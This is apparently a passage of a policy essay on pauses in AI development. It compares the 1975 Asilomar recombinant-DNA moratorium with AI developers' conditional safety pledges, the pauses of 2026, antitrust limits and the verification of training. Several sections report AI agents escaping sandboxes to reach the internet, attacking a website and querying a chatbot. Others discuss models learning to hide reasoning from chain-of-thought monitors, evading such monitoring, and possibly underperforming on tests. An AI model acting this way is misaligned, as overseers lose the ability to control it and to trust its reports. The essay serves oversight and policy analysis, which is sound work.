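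The application did not breach the moratorium, which concerned experiments rather than ownership, but it led to a quarrel. Stanford's lawyer asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign away any claim so that the two could be named as the only inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling refused. Morrow asked how Cohen and Boyer could patent methods that NIH had mostly paid for, and Helling thought any fair list of inventors would have to include Mertz, Morrow and others. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported that the biochemists were worried about how it looked for Stanford to apply for a patent while it advised other scientists to "go slow". They discussed abandoning the patent, but the university went ahead.

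Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants at Asilomar seem not to have known about it. When Helling asked Cohen about the application there, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen had said he would not profit personally, and he later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

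The halt held despite commercial interest, while profits were still distant and the people who expected them lost little by waiting. They could file for patents while the experiments were on hold, and the halt did not cover gene cloning for drug production. By 1977 the profits were much closer. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups were racing to produce insulin. One UCSF microbiologist blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" for damaging relations there. Even then, the rules pushed some competitors towards safer methods. Boyer, wary of the guidelines, had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which was not restricted in the same way, and Genentech won the race in 1978.

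### The question the organisers set

At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique for weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the organisers considered only the hazards of experiments that scientists wanted to do, and ignored what companies might do with the results. Few participants were experts in public health, and none represented environmental groups.

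Berg's defence is that the other questions were years away, while scientists were waiting to start the experiments. He and Baltimore also thought the conference succeeded because it kept to matters on which the participants had some expertise. This probably explains how they reached agreement in less than four days, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about companies. Stanford had already applied for its patent, and a representative of Eli Lilly, then the main American maker of insulin, attended the conference. Yet the organisers left companies to rules that did not bind them.

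Leaving out weapons probably made less difference, because the scientists at Asilomar could have done little to stop the Soviet weapons program. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference, but secretly used recombinant DNA techniques to develop such weapons.

The 1974 letter left it to a narrow group of scientists to decide when the evidence was good enough to lift the halt, and most of them wanted to do the experiments. They lifted it while the hazards were still largely unmeasured, and the technique turned out to be safe. Grace doubts that they would have stopped a large part of their own research if it had looked moderately dangerous but nobody could prove it.

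## AI developers' conditional pledges and pauses

The biologists who paused in 1974 decided for themselves when to start again. AI developers have kept the same power in their published safety policies, which list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards a company needs before it goes further. Three leading developers have also stated how a rival's conduct might change their own requirements.

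### The competitor clauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

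These are fairly good exit terms. The public acknowledgement serves as notice, although OpenAI need not give it in advance or consult anyone. The last condition sets a floor, which the naval escalator clause of 1930 lacked. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a reckless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 3. But the least careful company with a dangerous model determines that floor. The test of overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because once a reckless model is available, each company can truthfully say that loosening its own safeguards adds little risk, even if five companies doing so would together add a lot.

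OpenAI judges all of this itself. It may also change the clause. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outpaced its safeguards. The pledge was more conditional than its reputation suggests. It originally allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development, and after consulting governments. A footnote added in October 2024 also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would still have to acknowledge the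 overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

Google DeepMind has a looser provision. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Policy | What can release the company | Notice or limit on its departure |
|---|---|---|
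| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public acknowledgement; must stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | None stated |
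| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | None needed |

### Anthropic gives up its pledge

The last row describes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now consider delaying only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

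Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that scientists could not yet say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

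Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods of controlling risk were falling behind. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without any single event causing alarm.

The new condition is also weak because at most one developer can have a significant lead, and in a close race nobody does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to stop in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

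### The conditions of June 2026

In June, Anthropic said a joint pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It said it expected to join such a pause, which is weaker than promising to.

Every added party makes a conditional pause harder to complete. If a pause needed five laboratories, and each independently had an 80% chance of joining and proving it, all five would do so about a third of the time.

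Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls its writer's earlier description of the June position as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That was a fair description of its immediate effect, since no means of verification existed. But it overlooks that a company that has publicly stated its conditions will find it harder to refuse if others meet them.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition signed by many AI industry staff, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a pause possible. It did not call for a pause.

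### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI unilaterally stopped some of its training that summer. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave two reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

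OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company trained and tested at smaller scale. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

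OpenAI had already resumed the paused training when the public learned of the pause, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Much of the work on Astra stayed suspended because the company's rules required stronger safeguards before development could continue, which is roughly how its Preparedness Framework was written to work. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and began a limited release two days later.

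The new safeguards also required extra computing after training resumed. OpenAI built a monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and estimated it would use about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent training to find information offline got around the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the conditions for ending the pause. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses).

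OpenAI had therefore stated what it was stopping and what would end the halt, which is more than the superpowers did in 1958. But it did not say how long the pause might last or exactly which models it covered, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the magazine that the question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a superficial fix and restart as fast as it could. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout, as Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported. The company also said it would abandon the training run in which the escape occurred and begin a new one.

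During the pause, OpenAI's teams had agents try to break out of their own enclosures, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The broader pause probably lasted less than 11 days, because the company decided on it only after stopping the first run.

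OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused in sympathy and relied on public statements would have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. A developer that pauses alone has no obligation to tell anyone it is resuming, but a joint pause could hardly work without such notice.

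### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next AI model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic's CEO called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are so close together and are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The company also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and other teams to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. It could extend the delay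 if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | 18 August, after restarting |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August, while still on hold |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | 25 September; restart announced three weeks late |
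| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | October, in its prospectus; November, in Amodei's essay |

The delay probably set Anthropic back by much less than its length, because research that continues during a delay can improve the eventual training run. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. The median result in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is somewhat too low.

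### Whether anyone followed

No developer has said publicly that it paused because another had. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI announced its August pause. Meta seemed to be speeding up, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic later froze some of its reinforcement learning and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, but in response to break-ins by its own models. In November it told TechCrunch that its pretraining delay was not a response to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

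Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it has used a competitor clause. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the absence of one is decent evidence that the company hasn't used it. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, whose current policy lets it continue without announcing anything if it lacks a lead. Anthropic mainly used the competitive argument to rewrite its policy in February, before any rival had forced it to address the issue.

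The policies therefore make restraint depend on rivals, but each of the 2026 pauses began because a company was dissatisfied with its own models or security, much as the biologists had stopped over a danger in their own experiments. All the pauses were also short compared with the gap of a few months between leading companies. They are evidence that developers will accept losing days or weeks, but not that any developer would accept losing its position.

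### A wait before the next model

On 30 November both companies published proposals to restrain everyone. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had asked for coordination in September. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now set out principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model and submit to outside tests, audits and embedded evaluators, and the government could block models that were too dangerous.

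Amodei's most original proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He accepts that this already happens in small ways, but wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Researchers could study the new model during the wait, which a qualified agency could make much longer.

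Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait on itself. During that time, it may use the new model for security and safety research if it has first found the model safe for internal use.

During the wait, researchers keep using the old model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, they lose *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days in a wait of *W* days. If it speeds up research by 20%, they lose 12.5 days in a 75-day wait and about 2 days in a 14-day wait. If it doubles the speed, they lose 37.5 days and 7 days. The rule therefore slows developers most when AI contributes most to building AI, as Amodei intends. It also applies again to each new model, whereas Anthropic's pretraining delay happens once.

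Lifland's more detailed model gives results of the same order of magnitude. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up. These are medians with wide ranges, and he assumes that the wait covers every improvement in a model, however small. Amodei's rule would cover only a significant advance, so a company could avoid it by making many small ones. A company could also describe capabilities work as safety work. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two and has not said that anyone checks the 14 days.

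Some outside evidence suggests that the danger Amodei describes is real. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. But most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone, and METR called part of its evidence very hard to interpret.

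### Limits that rise with safeguards

OpenAI proposed two principles the same day. The first would limit how far AI may surpass people, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it went far beyond human understanding. The second would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models reliably.

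This kind of conditional pledge resembles the graded precautions of Asilomar more than a moratorium, because work continues and the permitted level of capability rises with the evidence. The harder problem is measuring capability in a way that every company accepts. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

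perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and developers have usually lowered it by pretraining on more data with more computing power.

Companies' perplexity figures are difficult to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms of the token probabilities sum to −100 for both. A model that divides the passage into 50 tokens has a perplexity of *e*², or about 7.4, while one that uses 40 longer tokens has a perplexity of *e*²·⁵, or about 12.2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on test passages that no model had seen in training. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures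 are hard to compare between laboratories.

Perplexity also leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same in OpenAI's own published record, although they were nearly three years apart. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

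OpenAI did not specify a threshold, a timetable or a body to enforce the limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. In a treaty, it would belong in the preamble. Amodei's proposal is closer to an operative article because it specifies a duration, a trigger and an agency that could extend it, although nobody had yet turned it into a bill.

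### Self-interest and capture

Outsiders have doubted the motives behind the pauses. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an August report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected comments from people who thought that OpenAI's pause might be marketing, or that other laboratories might copy it to explain away a disappointing training run. They could not tell from outside whether a pause was genuine. But the report also said that investors were unhappy because OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, which would make a pause an expensive form of marketing.

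Tech Trenches is just as suspicious of Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. The company released new models that month while delaying a training run that nobody outside could see. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The newsletter concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, even if the dates came only from Anthropic.

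Critics who allege regulatory capture argue that large companies want rules smaller rivals cannot afford. A company that has raised $81 billion in a share offering can more easily pay for audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small developers but burden any that are catching up. The waiting period, at least in Anthropic's trial form, instead slows the leader and gives followers time to catch up, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

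Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the language on state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying safety rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

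### China and the White House

Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates the lead over China at six to twelve months at most, which leaves little room even for his milder proposals. If Lifland is right that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the most important capabilities by 3.5 to 5 months, the wait would use up between 30% and 80% of that lead, assuming Chinese developers did not slow down too.

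Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so no American lead would be long enough and any slowdown would have to include China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He thinks America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. All of them are guessing how Chinese leaders would respond, and Lifland's plan depends most on their response.

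The White House has shown little interest in a slowdown. In September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed not to stifle AI. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not require anyone to slow down. OpenAI's leaders have presented a shared measure of capability as one way to carry out the accord.

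### American antitrust law

American law makes a joint pause riskier for companies than a unilateral one. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A company that decides by itself to stop a training run has made no agreement, which protects all the pauses of 2026. A rival could also have lawfully copied those pauses on its own judgment.

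A company that offers to stop if others do faces more legal risk. In 1958 the nuclear powers built a moratorium from separate public statements, and AI developers might try the same. But a court can infer an agreement from one company's offer and the others' conduct in response, and the notices and inspections that Felstead warns about would make an agreement easier to infer.

Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price argued before the US Supreme Court that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that a company or profession cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could argue that they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently than an agreement to halt output. That argument is much stronger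 for a rule about what reward graders may read than for a promise not to train a larger model.

Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". That may partly explain why he turned to legislation in November. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies would be obeying a law rather than making a pact, and they may lobby for such a law together. Congress could also exempt a particular agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act has long let the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and given them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Either route requires the support of a government that has so far declined to slow the industry.

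## Which training choices outsiders can check

Even if the law let developers agree to a joint pause, each would still need to know whether the others were complying. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. It lists claims that verification might cover, including the properties of a training run, the amount of computing power involved, and the safety tests a developer applied and their results.

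Outsiders can see the evidence for some claims about training but not others. They can look for the building full of chips and the electricity supply that a very large training run needs, and anyone can see a released model. But only the developer has records of what a reward grader read, which documents the developer removed from the training data, or how long its staff studied a model before using it. Some effects of training may not be recorded because the developer did not notice them.

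| Who can see it | Example | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | A data centre big enough for a very large training run | Count the chips and measure the power they draw | The same chips can train a model or serve customers |
| Only the developer | Whether reward graders read the chain of thought | Give an outside evaluator the training code and transcripts | The developer controls what the evaluator sees |
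| Possibly nobody | A model learning to leave bad aims out of its reasoning | Alter the reasoning in old transcripts and see whether the reward changes | It reveals pressure on the reasoning, but not what the model learned |

Outsiders cannot always check a figure that a developer publishes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its perplexity trend on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A rival has neither that code nor the models as they stood after pretraining, so it cannot repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small.

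### How grading can hide reasoning

Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example of how a grader that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide it, even if nobody intends this. The model does its tasks well, but in one attempt in a thousand it writes that it wants power. The grader marks those attempts down because the text looks bad, and the model learns to leave such sentences out, whether or not it still wants power.

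A model can hide only so much in this way. In another post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research distinguishes what a model tends to write down from what it must write down to solve a problem. Redwood thinks grading mostly changes the tendency, so a long and difficult plan should still show up in the text, while a brief thought, such as recognizing a test, might not. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests it was not using its wording as a private code. But Anthropic concedes that a model might subtly underperform on a test without writing out much reasoning.

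Researchers are less sure how training affects a model's deliberate control over its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a lack of control as reassuring. The researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI's study found that one form of reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold.

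Eight months later, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could increase control. The two studies may have covered different models and methods, but negotiators who relied on the March result might have written an agreement that treated more reinforcement learning as harmless. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since said its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

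### Promises and accidents

In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers only to consider how their decisions affected monitoring. Anthropic now goes further and says it does not train against any monitor that reads the chain of thought. Its April report disclosed two exceptions. Anthropic used filters that could read the reasoning when it selected some training data from earlier models' transcripts. It also accidentally exposed reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

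The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

Redwood counts this as at least the second such accident at Anthropic. An earlier error had let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

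In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later scanned its past runs and found the 1.5% exposure in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's staff study this problem closely and had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to prevent it, but they could not tell from outside that it had happened.

An inspector with access could have found the larger errors with little effort. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's 1.5% rate, the inspector would miss the fault 22% of the time. At 0.01%, the inspector would almost certainly miss it with 100 samples, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

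A computer can check a large number of transcripts to see whether the grader is reading the model's reasoning. It changes the reasoning in a transcript, leaves everything else alone, and runs the grader again. If the reward changes by more than the usual random variation, the grader is reading the reasoning. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process would have taken one person at Anthropic a couple of weeks.

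It is harder to find out whether the exposure did any damage. OpenAI showed that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly steady. Redwood noted that a rare effect could escape both tests. If the model revealed a bad aim in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, only about 15 attempts in every million would teach it to stop revealing that aim. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) That might still be enough in a large enough training run, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI did not publish the size of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood found OpenAI's case reasonable if one trusted the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumed that it was reporting selectively, as a rival deciding whether to hold back probably would.

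A developer could also obey the rule and still get the effect the rule is meant to prevent. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewarding a model for polite answers may also make its reasoning more polite. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that these indirect pressures matter more than the accidents.

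Researchers are only beginning to measure such pressures. On 3 December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduced a way to quantify which pressures make a trait more common during training. It notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. An agreement can hardly require developers to report effects they cannot yet measure.

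### Counting chips

The amount of computing a developer uses is the training choice that outsiders have the best chance of checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem into finding the chips and showing that they are not being used for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Later, servers around the world could locate chips by timing their replies to signals. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search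 for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer could spread training over many sites.

Power use is a much rougher guide. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. That is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot tell from electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

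A data centre could keep a log of what its chips did, and a verifier could re-run a random sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. If 1% of the log entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The verifier would then have to show that too little computing was left over for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days. If the verifier could account for 95% of them, 450,000 would remain, enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period. That would be too little for a forbidden run if the limit were 1 million chip-days. But three data centres of this size with the same gap would have a total of 1.35 million unexplained chip-days, which a developer might be able to combine.

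Governments could instead limit how fast groups of chips exchange data with anything outside the group. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with other groups. The slow links would be enough to carry customers' questions and answers, which are short pieces of text. Training a large model across many groups would be impractical, because the chips must keep exchanging updates to a huge number of model parameters.

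This works much better against pretraining than against reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts, which resembles ordinary use of the model. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but say agreements may later have to cover other stages. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining could become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their models.

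In principle, a verified log could also show what graders read. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because a verifier must establish which models, data and code a developer used and can then run the relevant tests on them. To check whether graders read the chain of thought, the verifier could alter the reasoning and re-run the grader. But this would require records of the grading as well as the training, and those records would contain some of the company's most valuable secrets.

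### How ready the checks are

These are the two papers' own estimates:

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Possible immediately, with access |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip computed | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips might need replacing |
| Sealed devices attached to existing chips | Whether the work matches the log | One version possible in under two years; stronger ones need new hardware |
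| Power sensors and re-running logged work | Whether the log is true and complete | No reliable way yet to detect code and data made to fool the check |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Ready soonest, but of unclear effectiveness |

Scher and Thiergart thought most of their methods would need years of research before they could be used. In a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues list six largely independent approaches and say the technical ones could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so none of the six covers smaller experiments.

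Both estimates are at least a year old, but the tools have not yet been developed. In July 2026, AI company staff were still petitioning the US government to help develop them.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed avoiding most of these problems by controlling what chips can do. Their article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, summarized a report by a larger group they belong to. Their "hardwired pause" would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that run only approved models, for example by building a model's architecture and weights into the chip. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available.

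The proposal depends on the chip industry having few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML relies on a single German firm for its mirrors. The professors believe that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's best models, and would have to convince everyone else that the chips were serving customers.

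They acknowledge serious difficulties. Governments would need a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. Companies that already had frontier models might become monopolists, and American and Chinese leaders might lack the patience.

Existing chips seem to be the pause's greatest weakness, because until governments retired them, it would depend on the same inspections and logs as any other limit. But a completed pause would largely remove the need to check how companies reward new frontier models, because they could not train any. The exception would be internationally run research centres, where scientists could still use training chips for declared work in the open. The pause would be a much greater sacrifice than keeping graders away from the chain of thought.

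### Asking the staff

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal things that no sensor would detect. If a company secretly decided to grade its models' reasoning, the engineers who wrote the graders would know. Baker and colleagues think the effectiveness of such programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. But whistleblowers cannot report an accident that nobody has noticed, and all known cases of graders reading the chain of thought appear to have been mistakes or misunderstandings.

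Staff also need to feel safe talking to outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. He does not judge whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company, so they could examine training as it happens. Amodei proposed that they examine training processes as well as finished models. He called embedding them the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

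By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
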